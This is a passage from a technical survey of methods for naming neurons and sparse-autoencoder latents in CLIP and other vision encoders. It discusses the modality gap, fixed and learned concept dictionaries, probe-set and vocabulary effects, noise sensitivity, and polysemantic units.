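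A second test used the SUN Attributes data set, whose photographs carry annotations for 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named the latents from these 102 words, discarded those with a low cosine, and merged all latents with the same name by taking their highest activation. They then chose a threshold for each attribute on held-out images and compared the predicted attributes with the annotations by the Jaccard index:

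true positives / (true positives + false negatives + false positives)

The average score over images was 18.3%. An image with ten annotated and ten predicted attributes would score 3/17 = 17.6% if three of the predictions were right. Comparing each image's CLIP embedding directly with the attribute words gave 22.0%, and earlier work reported 15.7% in a similar setting. The named latents therefore kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise these attributes but did not improve on it. Because of the merging, the score also describes groups of latents. With 8,192 latents and 102 words, about 80 latents shared each name on average before the filtering, and one good latent could make up for several badly named ones.

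### Two kinds of bridge

The vocabulary limits how specific a name can be. Two latents shared the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the matching name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds. Similarly, the names of two "tree" latents changed to "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a richer vocabulary, and to "ornaments" and "branches" when "tree" was missing.

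"Prague" is a sensible nearest neighbour but a misleading label, because someone who saw only the name would expect the latent to respond to the city's castle and not to an arch bridge in another country. A low cosine might reveal the problem, since the right word should be closer than a substitute, but only if we know what cosine a good name normally has.

### Classifiers built from named latents

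Rao and colleagues used the named latents to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on a set of named concepts and predicts its class from a weighted sum of the scores. They used the same latents for every data set and trained only the weights. The table gives accuracy with the ResNet-50. The linear probe classifies from CLIP's embedding without concepts, and zero-shot CLIP picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM are earlier bottleneck models with concepts chosen for each task.

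| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.6% | 38.7% | 75.6% | 41.6% |
| LF-CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | not reported | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |

With the larger ViT-B/16, Discover-then-Name beat all three bottleneck models on every data set, including Places365 (55.1% against 52.6% for CDM). These figures show that the latents preserve the information needed for classification. They are not evidence that the names are accurate, because shuffling the names among the latents would leave every prediction unchanged.

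An experiment on Waterbirds-100 did depend on the names. In its training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the background. The test images also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier with five latents per class and used the names to sort the ten latents into bird latents and others. For landbirds, the bird latents were "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow", and the others were "forest" and "clic". For waterbirds, the bird latents were "gull" and "ducks", and the others were "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then removed either the bird latents or the others, without retraining the classifier.

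| Test images | All ten latents | Only the bird latents | Only the other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

This is the strongest evidence for the names in Discover-then-Name. Without the bird latents, the classifier got more than 70% of the birds on unfamiliar backgrounds wrong, as expected if the remaining latents mostly tracked the background. But the experiment depended only on telling birds from everything else. The results would look the same if the "sparrow" latent responded to any small brown bird. Rao and colleagues found no very fine concepts, such as parts of a bird's body, and suggest that a larger training set would help.

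### What the modality gap does to a cosine

Although CLIP's training pulls matching images and texts together, their embeddings end up in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that the cosine between two images or two captions is usually clearly positive, while the cosine between an image and a caption is closer to zero. Mahajan and colleagues discuss two explanations from earlier work. One is that the two encoders may already produce separate, narrow cones of embeddings before training. The other is that training may push the two kinds of embedding apart because images contain more information than their captions.

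The gap might seem to rule out a search for the nearest word, but much of it cancels. Write the unit-length embedding of each word as

t_w = μ + s_w

where μ is the mean over the vocabulary and s_w is the part specific to the word. The specific parts average to zero. For a decoder vector p of length 1,

cos(p, t_w) = p · μ + p · s_w

The first term is the same for every word, so it cannot change how the words rank for a given latent. But it affects comparisons between latents, as this example with invented numbers shows.

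| Latent | Word | Shared part p · μ | Word-specific part p · s_w | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "dog" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A | "wolf" | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| A | "bridge" | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| B | "dog" | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| B | "wolf" | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| B | "bridge" | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Latent B has the higher best cosine (0.34 against 0.25), but "bridge" matches it barely better than an average word does, while "dog" clearly matches latent A. A cut-off of 0.3 would keep the worse name and reject the better one. Rao and colleagues used raw cosines both to group latents for the user study and to filter them for SUN Attributes, so differences in the shared part may have affected both. The cosine must still reflect quality to some extent, since consistency rose with it in the study. Subtracting the latent's mean cosine over the whole vocabulary, which equals p ·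 μ, would be a simple correction.

The shared mean also makes the differences between words smaller. Since every t_w has length 1 and the specific parts s_w average to zero, the mean squared length of s_w is 1 − ‖μ‖². If the average cosine between two words were 0.7, ‖μ‖² would be about 0.7 and a typical s_w would have length √0.3 ≈ 0.55. The differences that decide a name would then be about 55% as large as they would be without a shared mean, so small errors in the decoder vector could more easily change which name is chosen.

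Subtracting μ from the word embeddings does not change the ranking of the words, but rescaling the results to length 1 can. Suppose one word has a specific part of length 0.7 and a score p · s_w of 0.14, and another has one of length 0.4 and a score of 0.10. The first word ranks higher before rescaling. Afterwards the scores are 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20 and 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the second ranks higher. Rescaling favours words close to the mean, which have the shortest specific parts.

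### Separate directions for images and text

This algebra covers only the offset that all words share. The image and text directions for "baseball" could also differ in a way specific to that word. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this by training one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings from the same model. They paired latents whose activations rose and fell together over matching images and captions, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between their decoder vectors.

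A pair that responded to baseball had an activation correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. A pair that responded to policemen had a distance of 0.50. In all four models tested, including CLIP and SigLIP2, distances stayed well above zero even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8. Training noise probably accounts for only part of these distances. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) retrained an SAE on SigLIP2 from different random starts, and the 512 most heavily used latents had an average similarity of 0.92 to their counterparts, a distance of 0.08.

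A distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58. The image direction φ is then a mixture of the text direction ψ and a perpendicular direction r:

φ = 0.58ψ + 0.81r

A word's score is therefore 0.58 ψ · t_w + 0.81 r · t_w. The first term ranks words as the text direction would, with margins shrunk to 58%. The second can change the ranking only to the extent that it favours some words over others. If r encoded something purely visual that no word describes, it would add nearly the same amount to every score and the name would not change. If r pointed partly towards "stadium", a baseball latent might be named "stadium". Lee and colleagues' distances do not distinguish these cases, but Rao and colleagues' many sensible names suggest that the first case is common, at least among latents with high cosines.

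Papadimitriou and colleagues studied the gap inside a single dictionary. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on a mixture of image and text embeddings from four models, and gave each latent a modality score:

mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on texts)

A latent with mean activations of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.9. Almost all latents scored close to 0 or 1, so a concept that occurs in both images and captions usually has one latent for images and another for captions.

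Lee and colleagues explain this split by arguing that a sufficiently large dictionary reconstructs best when it learns a separate latent for each direction. For baseball, the two directions have a cosine of 0.58. A single latent halfway between them would have a squared cosine of (1 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.79 with each and would leave 21% of the squared length unexplained, whereas two separate latents would leave none. Other researchers have added training terms that force images and texts to share latents, and Lee and colleagues argue that such terms worsen reconstruction. Sharing could still make naming easier, because the shared decoder vector for baseball would have a cosine of √0.79 ≈ 0.89 with the text direction instead of 0.58.

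A latent that responds only to images can still point in a direction that words share. Papadimitriou and colleagues write in their introduction that a large proportion of latents are almost perpendicular to the subspace that separates images from texts, but they write in their abstract that many latents are close to that subspace. If the introduction is right, the nearest-word rule can work for latents that no text activates.

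Their bridge score finds such connections. It multiplies how strongly an image latent and a text latent are active together on matching pairs by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. An image latent could also be named by reading the captions that most activate its text partner. These names could be phrases instead of single words, but finding the partner would again require probe images, this time with captions.

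### Units that respond to words

One could also feed word embeddings to an ordinary SAE and name each latent after the word that activates it most. For an SAE trained on images, the modality gap is a bigger problem here than in the nearest-word rule. With e as the latent's row of the encoder, b as the decoder offset and c as the latent's own encoder offset, the activation for a word is

ReLU(e · (t_w − b) + c)

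Since b is probably close to the mean image embedding, t_w − b contains the whole gap between the mean image and text embeddings. This gap shifts the latent's pre-activation by the same amount for every word, so it doesn't change how the words rank before the ReLU. But if the shift is large and negative, the ReLU outputs zero for all 20,000 words and the latent gets no name.

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a new CLIP whose own units are sparse. The researchers mainly added a ReLU after the final projection, so that no unit can be negative, and widened the projection of a ViT-L/14 from 768 to 55,296 units. They trained the network on 2.2 billion image–text pairs with CLIP's usual objective and no reconstruction term. In the sparser of two versions, about 260 units (0.47%) are active on a typical input. Most units respond to both images and text, the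 reverse of what Papadimitriou and colleagues found for SAE latents.

To name the units, Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and recorded which ones activated each unit most. They compared these words with each unit's top images among 80,000 web pictures. The "dog" unit responds to photographs of dogs, abstract dog logos and the printed word "dog". Another unit responds to British money, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. Using the strongest word as the label would name this unit after a city, much as the nearest-word rule gave "prague" for a bridge. Qin and colleagues used some human judgement to name it "British" instead.

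They report a close match between words and images for most units but support it mainly with examples. The match needs checking because the image and text encoders have separate projections, and only the training objective makes unit 5,000 of one correspond to unit 5,000 of the other. A steering experiment provides indirect evidence. They attached the network to a language model and asked it about the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they set to zero the units that the true class name activated most, and raised those that the name of another, random class activated most. The answers moved away from the true class and towards the new one. Changing one or two units at moderate strength worked best, while larger changes often produced abnormally long, broken answers. Units chosen only by their response to words therefore affected the language model's answers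 about images, as we would expect if the names were accurate.

On six standard classification tests, the sparser version matched an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison (both averaged 75.1%), but it was worse at finding the image that belongs to a caption (41.8% against 45.5%). The main limitation is that the names apply only to the new network and not to the units of the CLIP models already in use, which an SAE can at least approximate.

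### Fixing the words first

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, removes the naming step altogether. Its dictionary consists of text embeddings for 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen from the most frequent ones in a large set of web captions. The researchers dropped near-duplicates with a cosine above 0.9. For each image, the method finds a small set of words whose weighted embeddings add up to the image's embedding. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), which contrasts this fixed dictionary with Rao and colleagues' learned one, writes the objective as

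minimise ‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where a is the image embedding, the columns of D are the text embeddings, and c holds the weights. Bhalla and colleagues also require every weight to be zero or positive, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning, and recommend about 10 to 30 active words per image.

Bhalla and colleagues must first remove the modality gap, because a sum of word embeddings with positive weights stays in the region of the text embeddings and cannot reach the image embeddings. They subtract the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean word embedding from each word embedding, then rescale the results to length 1.

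SpLiCE fixes its words in advance, so the risk of error lies in the weights rather than the names. If "bridge" were missing from the list, Discover-then-Name would still learn a good latent but call it "prague", while SpLiCE would have no such latent and might describe a photograph of a bridge as a mixture of "river", "stone" and "prague". SpLiCE's reconstructions nearly matched CLIP's own embeddings in zero-shot classification but matched them much less closely in cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that their words capture the meaning of an image and leave out the rest. Some of what is left out could equally be visual concepts with no word on the list, or the image-specific directions that Lee and colleagues measured.

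SpLiCE is well suited to studying a set of images. Bhalla and colleagues used it to discover that many pictures of women in CIFAR-100 show them in swimwear. A learned dictionary is a better starting point for studying which concepts CLIP has learned, because it can contain concepts nobody thought to list.

Mahajan and colleagues combined the two by setting an SAE's decoder vectors to the text embeddings of chosen concepts and training only the encoder. The images were coloured, distorted handwritten digits with 26 attribute values, and the SAE had one latent for each value. The two latents they plot, for "swelling" and "no swelling", separated images almost perfectly by the assigned value and were at chance for unrelated attributes. Setting the three latents for line thickness to zero reduced accuracy on thickness to nearly chance and barely affected the other attributes. The names were thus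 accurate on this small artificial dataset, where the vocabulary covered everything that varied. Mahajan and colleagues call the fixed list too restrictive for natural images, for which they return to learned decoder vectors.

### Naming the axes of a rotation

The nearest-word rule needs only a direction in CLIP's shared space, so it also works without an SAE. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) learn a rotation of the embedding space so that a few coordinates hold most of each embedding. They train the rotation to minimise the error in reconstructing each embedding from its k largest rotated coordinates. They then name each new axis with the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. One axis, named "lure", responds most strongly to pictures of caught fish and people fishing.

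In a user study, participants preferred the rotation's words for an image to those from a Matryoshka SAE, and more often judged individual words relevant. For a picture of a dog, the rotation gave "dog", "husky" and "wolf", while the SAE's words included "marley" and "petrol". The study tested words for images, so its results don't show whether the rotation found better directions or just ones closer to the right words.

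A rotation has only as many axes as the embedding has dimensions, so it offers far fewer names than a large dictionary. Its coordinates can also be negative, unlike the latents of a standard SAE. Kubaty and colleagues keep the coordinates that are largest in absolute value, but their published rule gives a name only to the positive direction of each axis. If an image had a strongly negative value on the "lure" axis, "lure" would probably be the wrong word for that value.

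### Inner layers and encoders without text

All of these rules work only in CLIP's final shared space. A token in the inner layers of a ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers and a text embedding has 768, so the cosine between them is undefined. Applying CLIP's final projection to an inner decoder vector would give it the right length but skip the layers that normally transform the vector first. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so even its final-layer vectors can't be compared with words in this way.

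A learned mapping can supply the missing connection. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reuses a language model's labelled SAE, and its method works for DINOv2 as well as for CLIP. With the smallest language model, DINOv2 scored 92.7% on localisation, against 20.1% for CLIP. The researchers also removed objects from the model's description by subtracting a named latent's decoder vector from the object's tokens, or replaced them by adding another decoder vector. They report improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the best methods that edit only the vision encoder.

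Another option is to start from a concept and look for matching latents. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this for the inner layers of an image generator. A segmentation network marks where a concept such as "horse" appears in generated pictures, and the method ranks latents by how much larger their share of the total activation is there than on other concepts. It then searches for the smallest group of latents that lets a simple classifier reach 95% of the accuracy it has with all of them. The method doesn't require a shared space with text, but it again needs images, and latents that match none of the chosen concepts remain unnamed.

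## How probe images and vocabulary limit what a label can say

A neuron or latent can get a wrong label even when the matching rule works perfectly. If no probe image shows what the unit responds to, or no word on the list describes it, a labelling method usually returns the closest wrong label. Network Dissection, for example, can choose only from Broden's concepts, and CLIP-Dissect's labels for output units were much closer to the true class names when its word list included those names.

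### The same neurons with two probe sets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes in Places365. They used 19,733 images from ADE20K for one run and 10,103 from Pascal for the other, both part of Broden. The labels of 123 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 on both sets. The table shows five of these neurons.

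| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV monitor | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

The main text counts 60 neurons whose two labels are very different, and the appendix counts 69, roughly half in either case. The comparison changes both the images and the vocabulary, because each collection has its own list of annotated concepts. CLIP-Dissect can change one without the other. Its labels for output units got worse when CIFAR-100 replaced ImageNet as the probe set and the vocabulary stayed at the same 20,000 words.

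Part of the effect probably comes from Network Dissection's threshold, which marks a neuron's top 0.5% of positions across whichever image set is used. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. If a dog fills a fifth of each of those images, dogs cover 2.4% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.1% in ADE20K. A perfect dog neuron could have its whole mask on dogs in Pascal, for an IoU of 0.5 / 2.4 = 0.21. In ADE20K, at least four fifths of the mask must fall on something else. Suppose half the mask falls on rugs, which cover 0.5% of the pixels. "Rug" then scores 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 and "dog" at most 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20, so the dog neuron is labeled "rug".

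A sparse latent can avoid this error if it is treated as active whenever its value exceeds zero, because the cut-off then no longer depends on the probe images. With this cut-off, a latent that fires only on dogs has a smaller mask in ADE20K instead of one that also covers rugs.

Polysemantic neurons are another possible explanation, because a neuron that responds to both horses and pool tables could get either label. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check can miss polysemantic neurons, because on a probe set with hardly any horses, "horse" would score below 0.04 even for a neuron that responds to them.

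The probe images also affect directions learned from annotated examples. For each of 32 concepts, researchers trained a linear classifier on each of two probe sets to separate activations for images with the concept from activations for images without it. They used each classifier's weights as the concept's direction. The classifiers worked well on both sets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

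Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe set to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images. Dataset size may explain some of this gap, since a 60% training split gives about 32 images per scene class for ADE20K and 17 for Pascal.

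### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "bathtub" suggests that the network detects bathtubs and uses them to identify the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers for Broden's concepts and the Places365 classes on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. The concepts were harder to predict than the classes, with a median average precision, adjusted for differences in frequency, of 7.6% compared with 37.5%. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for annotated attributes and 65.9% for species.

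The gap remained among concepts that an earlier method had picked to explain a class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five main concepts scored 39.9% (toilet), 18.8% (shower), 12.6% (countertop), 11.1% (bathtub) and 9.6% (screen door). All ten scene classes examined had at least one concept harder to learn than the class itself.

A neuron labelled "screen door" may therefore respond to something easier to recognise that often appears near screen doors. However, the comparison between concepts and scene classes favours the classes, because the scene classifier learned them from a large data set built for that purpose, while a concept could enter the test with just over ten positive examples. A concept's low score may reflect too few examples rather than a limit of the network.

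Beattie and colleagues' coverage figures are the nearest equivalent for latents. Even in the best dictionary in the earlier table, no latent reached an average precision of 0.3 for about 42% of ADE20K's classes. A method limited to ADE20K's class names could still label a latent with any of these classes.

### Noise in the probe images

Adding slight noise to the probe images can change the labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random Gaussian noise to the probe images and relabelled the neurons of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, is about five of the 255 brightness steps, and the pictures look unchanged even at 0.05. The table gives the share of labels that changed in the last convolutional layer.

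| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The abstract's figure of up to 28% is the result for MILAN, and Network Dissection was far more stable at the same noise level. Any new word counted as a change for Network Dissection, whereas a MILAN description counted as changed only if its BERTScore against the old one was 0.642 or lower, a cut-off the researchers set after judging 500 pairs by hand. Noise can also affect MILAN in two ways, by altering which images activate the neuron most and by altering how the captioning model describes them, so some of the 28.7% may come from the captioning model rather than the neuron.

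Labels in earlier layers were more stable under Network Dissection. At 0.02, about 1% of labels changed in the fourth block of layers and none in the third. Perturbations designed to change labels did so much more effectively than random noise, so a probe set from an untrusted source could give a misleading account of a network.

Srivastava and colleagues tested only neurons, and sparsity could make the labels of latents either more or less stable than those of neurons. A TopK SAE can turn a small change in its input into a large change in a latent's activation. In the toy dictionary of the first section, latent 2 had an encoder output of 0.92 and latent 3 had 0.60, and only the two largest outputs were kept. Noise that moved both to about 0.76 could drop latent 2 from 0.92 to zero. This matters mostly for weak activations, because strong ones are far above the cut-off. But sparsity also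 limits how much the top images can change. A neuron may have hundreds of images with nearly the same activation, any of which could enter its top 15, whereas a latent active on 21 images has only six others that could. Labels based on top images might therefore be more stable for latents, as long as noise doesn't activate them on new images. Repeating the experiment on a dictionary would take little compute with CLIP-Dissect.

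### A second choice of images

Labeling SAE latents instead of neurons adds a second choice of data, because the latents depend on the images used to train the SAE. If those images contain no X-rays, training does not reward a latent for fractures, even if the network represents fractures well. The SAE would have to reconstruct an X-ray's activations from latents learned for other things, and no choice of probe images could produce an accurate "fracture" label. This gap is hard to notice when researchers use ImageNet both to train the SAE and to probe it, because the probe images lack the same concepts as the training images.

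An SAE's training images can also add spurious latents. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), a paper on language models, cites evidence that SAEs trained on random or unfamiliar data often learn artefacts of the data instead of patterns internal to the model. It proposes training on text the model itself generated. Image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 cannot generate pictures, so vision researchers have to find a suitable image collection.

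Two DINOv2 latents found by Stevens and colleagues show how a few probe images can mislead. One fired on pictures of Brazil but responded most strongly to lamps in ImageNet. The other was the closest match they found to CLIP's "crash" latent. It fired on some of the crash pictures, but its top ImageNet images did not show crashes. Such matches are likely when someone searches a large dictionary with only a few pictures. If each of 24,576 latents were active on a tenth of all images, independently of the others, about two or three would be active on all four pictures in any given set of four by chance.

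A small probe set may not activate a rare latent at all. If a latent is active on a share *f* of images, the chance that none of N random images activates it is (1 − *f*)^N. For a latent active on one image in 10,000, this chance is 36% for a set the size of Pascal, 14% for one the size of ADE20K and 0.7% for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For a latent active on one image in 100,000, the chances for the same three sets are 90%, 82% and 61%. These figures assume that the probe images resemble those on which the rate was measured. If the probe set leaves out a latent's subject, the latent will not activate however many images the set contains, and it will look like a dead latent. Checking whether it activates on the SAE's own training images would distinguish the two cases.

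Naming a latent from its decoder vector avoids these problems because it uses no probe images, but it relies on CLIP's text encoder. A word in the vocabulary can still have a poor embedding, for instance if it was rare in CLIP's training captions. Adding "arch bridge" to Rao and colleagues' vocabulary fixed a label only because CLIP already embedded that phrase near pictures of arch bridges. Captions also seldom mention blur, cropping or an object's position, so they provide little signal for aligning words for these properties with images that show them, and a larger vocabulary cannot fix that.

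### Local and global latents

Most vocabularies consist largely of names for things that occupy a place in an image. Ro and colleagues asked a different question about CLIP's latents, namely how much of the image a latent draws on, which they call its information scope. Their measure builds on the shifted crops described in the first section. For each latent:

1. Take the five ImageNet validation images that activate it most.
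2. Cut two crops from each, the second one patch further down and to the right.
3. Record the latent's activations over the region that both crops share, and scale each map so that it adds up to 1.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the maps, the least total movement that turns one into the other. Divide by the region's diagonal and average over the five images.

The contextual dependency score is the distance a latent's activation moves between two overlapping crops, divided by the diagonal of the region they share. A CLIP ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 by 14 patches, so the shared region is 13 by 13 and its diagonal is 13√2, or about 18.4. A latent that fires on the same dog's ear in both crops scores 0. If its activation moves three rows and four columns, the distance is 5 and the score is 5 / 18.4, or about 0.27.

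Most latents had scores near zero, and the rest formed separate peaks at higher values. For each model, Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the near-zero scores and the higher peaks (0.14 for ViT-B/16) and called latents below it local and those above it global. On ordinary tokens in ViT-B/16, local latents had an average activation of 31.5 and global latents 1.7. On outlier tokens, which are thought to hold information about the whole image, local latents averaged 10.4 and global latents 83.5.

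They then subtracted one group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear classifiers on what was left. ImageNet accuracy measures recognition of the whole image. ADE20K scores are the mean IoU between predicted and annotated regions, in per cent.

| CLIP model | Share of latents that are global | ImageNet: original | Without local | Without global | ADE20K: original | Without local | Without global |
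|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 74.8 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15% | 80.8 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 32% | 80.7 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

Removing the local latents greatly reduced performance on segmentation, which requires knowing what is where. It reduced classification performance much less in the larger models, and improved it in the last one. DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3 (a transformer trained on class labels) showed the same pattern for segmentation. The local group is larger and accounts for most of the activation on ordinary tokens, so the drop in segmentation may partly reflect how much activation was removed. The contrast between the two tasks is therefore better evidence for the distinction than that drop alone. Removing an equal amount of activation at random would show how much of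 the drop comes from the amount removed.

The shares of global latents are approximate. The two groups add up to the whole dictionary, including any latents that never fire. Those latents have no map to compare, and the paper does not state how they were scored.

The score is also narrower than its name suggests, because it measures whether a latent's activation stays in place when the context shifts slightly, not whether the latent uses only local evidence. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a "roaring face" latent that depends on eyes and a nose appearing together, although its activation map alone might suggest an open mouth. Moving the crop by one patch would usually leave the whole face in view, so the activation of such a latent could remain on the mouth and the latent would count as local.

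A high score is a reason not to name a latent after the patch where it fires. Ro and colleagues show some global latents with diffuse maps and top images that have little in common, and others that fire on broadly related scenes. A label for the whole scene might suit the latents that fire on related scenes, but it is unclear whether any label would suit the others.

### Latents that no noun fits

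The roaring-face latent needs a label that describes a combination of parts, because "mouth" would also predict activations on closed mouths and on mouths without a visible face. The "Elsewhere" latents in DINO are even harder to label, because they require a description such as "background of a picture that contains a rabbit". A person can write descriptions like these, but a method that picks labels from a list of objects can't produce them.

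Written text gives a clearer example. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on CLIP's attention heads, the parallel units that make up a self-attention layer. A transcoder works like an SAE but predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. Some of its sparse latents fired on visually similar images, such as Siamese cats. Others fired on images that shared nothing except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

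Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds by the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a latent's images, with a low value suggesting a text latent. A low value would normally suggest a latent with no clear meaning, so using this score to discard incoherent latents would discard text latents too. CLIP-Dissect would also label text latents poorly, because no common noun fits both a camera lens and an unrelated object with similar lettering. Zhang and colleagues' label for the word "Barcelona" on street signs suggests that a captioning model that reads text could do better.

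In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues insert text at a known place in an image and estimate how much additional attention to each patch would raise the latent's activation. They average the positive estimates separately over the text patches and the other patches, then divide the first average by the sum of the two. Averages of 0.06 and 0.02 would give a score of 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75, indicating that the text contributes more per patch than the rest of the image. They average this score over a head's latents to find heads that process text, but the score could also flag individual latents for a label such as "printed word".

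A latent could also respond to position, for example by firing on the third row of patches regardless of content. Ro and colleagues' score would count such a latent as local. When the crop moves one patch down and one patch sideways, the activation stays in the crop's third row, so it moves down one row relative to the picture. It spans the full width of the shared region in both crops, so the sideways shift adds nothing and the distance is 1. In ViT-B/16 the score would be 1 / 18.4 = 0.054, below the threshold of 0.14. Blank or shuffled images would reveal the latent's dependence on position, because its activation would stay in the same place.

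### A missing word or a missing concept

A low similarity score between a latent and its best label, or a low cosine with the nearest word, has at least two possible explanations. The vocabulary may lack a word for the concept the latent detects, or there may be no concept that a person could use to predict the latent's activations.

If a phrase added to the vocabulary predicts a latent's activations on fresh images much better than the old label did, the vocabulary had lacked a word for the latent's concept, as it had for the two kinds of bridge. Failing to find a better phrase is less informative, because the right phrase may still be missing or the scoring model may not understand it. Comparisons with human annotations, like those of Klotz and colleagues, have the same limit. A strong match is evidence that a latent detects a human concept, but a latent that matches no annotation may detect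 something nobody annotated.

A better test of the second explanation would use images without labels. People would see ten images that activate a latent, then sort new images by whether they activate it. If they sorted well above chance but every available label predicted activation badly, the problem would be a missing word. If they sorted no better than chance, a missing concept would become more likely. Ramaswamy and colleagues' user study suggests that people can learn a good deal from examples alone. Participants tried to pick which of four classes a network had predicted. They were right 60.0% of the time with ten example images per class, compared with 64.8% with explanations made of eight named concepts and 25% for guessing. The study tested whole classes, which may be easier to recognise than latents.

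In the sorting test, the images that do not activate the latent should resemble those that do, or people could succeed with a concept that is much too broad. For patch-level latents, participants should also see where in each image the latent activates. A failure applies only to the people who took part, since a radiologist or a birdwatcher may recognise a pattern that others miss.

Even consistent failure to name a latent would not show that the network uses a concept foreign to people, because the latent may be an accident of SAE training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the latents in a large SAE trained on a language model were shared between training runs that differed only in their random seed. An unnameable latent is more likely to reflect something the network represents if it reappears in several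 SAEs trained on different images.

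## One label per unit, and what splitting and retraining do to it

The basic labelling methods give each unit a single label. For a polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, any short label would leave out some of the images that activate it. Some researchers have therefore written fuller descriptions of neurons, while others hope to replace neurons with sparse latents that need only one label each.

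### What a single label misses

A polysemantic unit can get a label that fits none of its concepts. Suppose a neuron's two strongest images show a cat and a car, and CLIP gives the word "cat" a probability of 0.5 on the first and 0.0001 on the second. CLIP-Dissect's WPMI multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.00005. If a vague word such as "front" has a probability of 0.01 on both images, its product is 0.0001, so it scores higher than "cat" when the two words have equal priors.

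Even if the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show the same thing, its weaker activations may come from something else. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much these weaker activations matter. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image. They sorted the images by that channel's original activation and added up the sizes of the changes.

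| Strongest images included | Share of the neuron's total effect, all layers | Share in the last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

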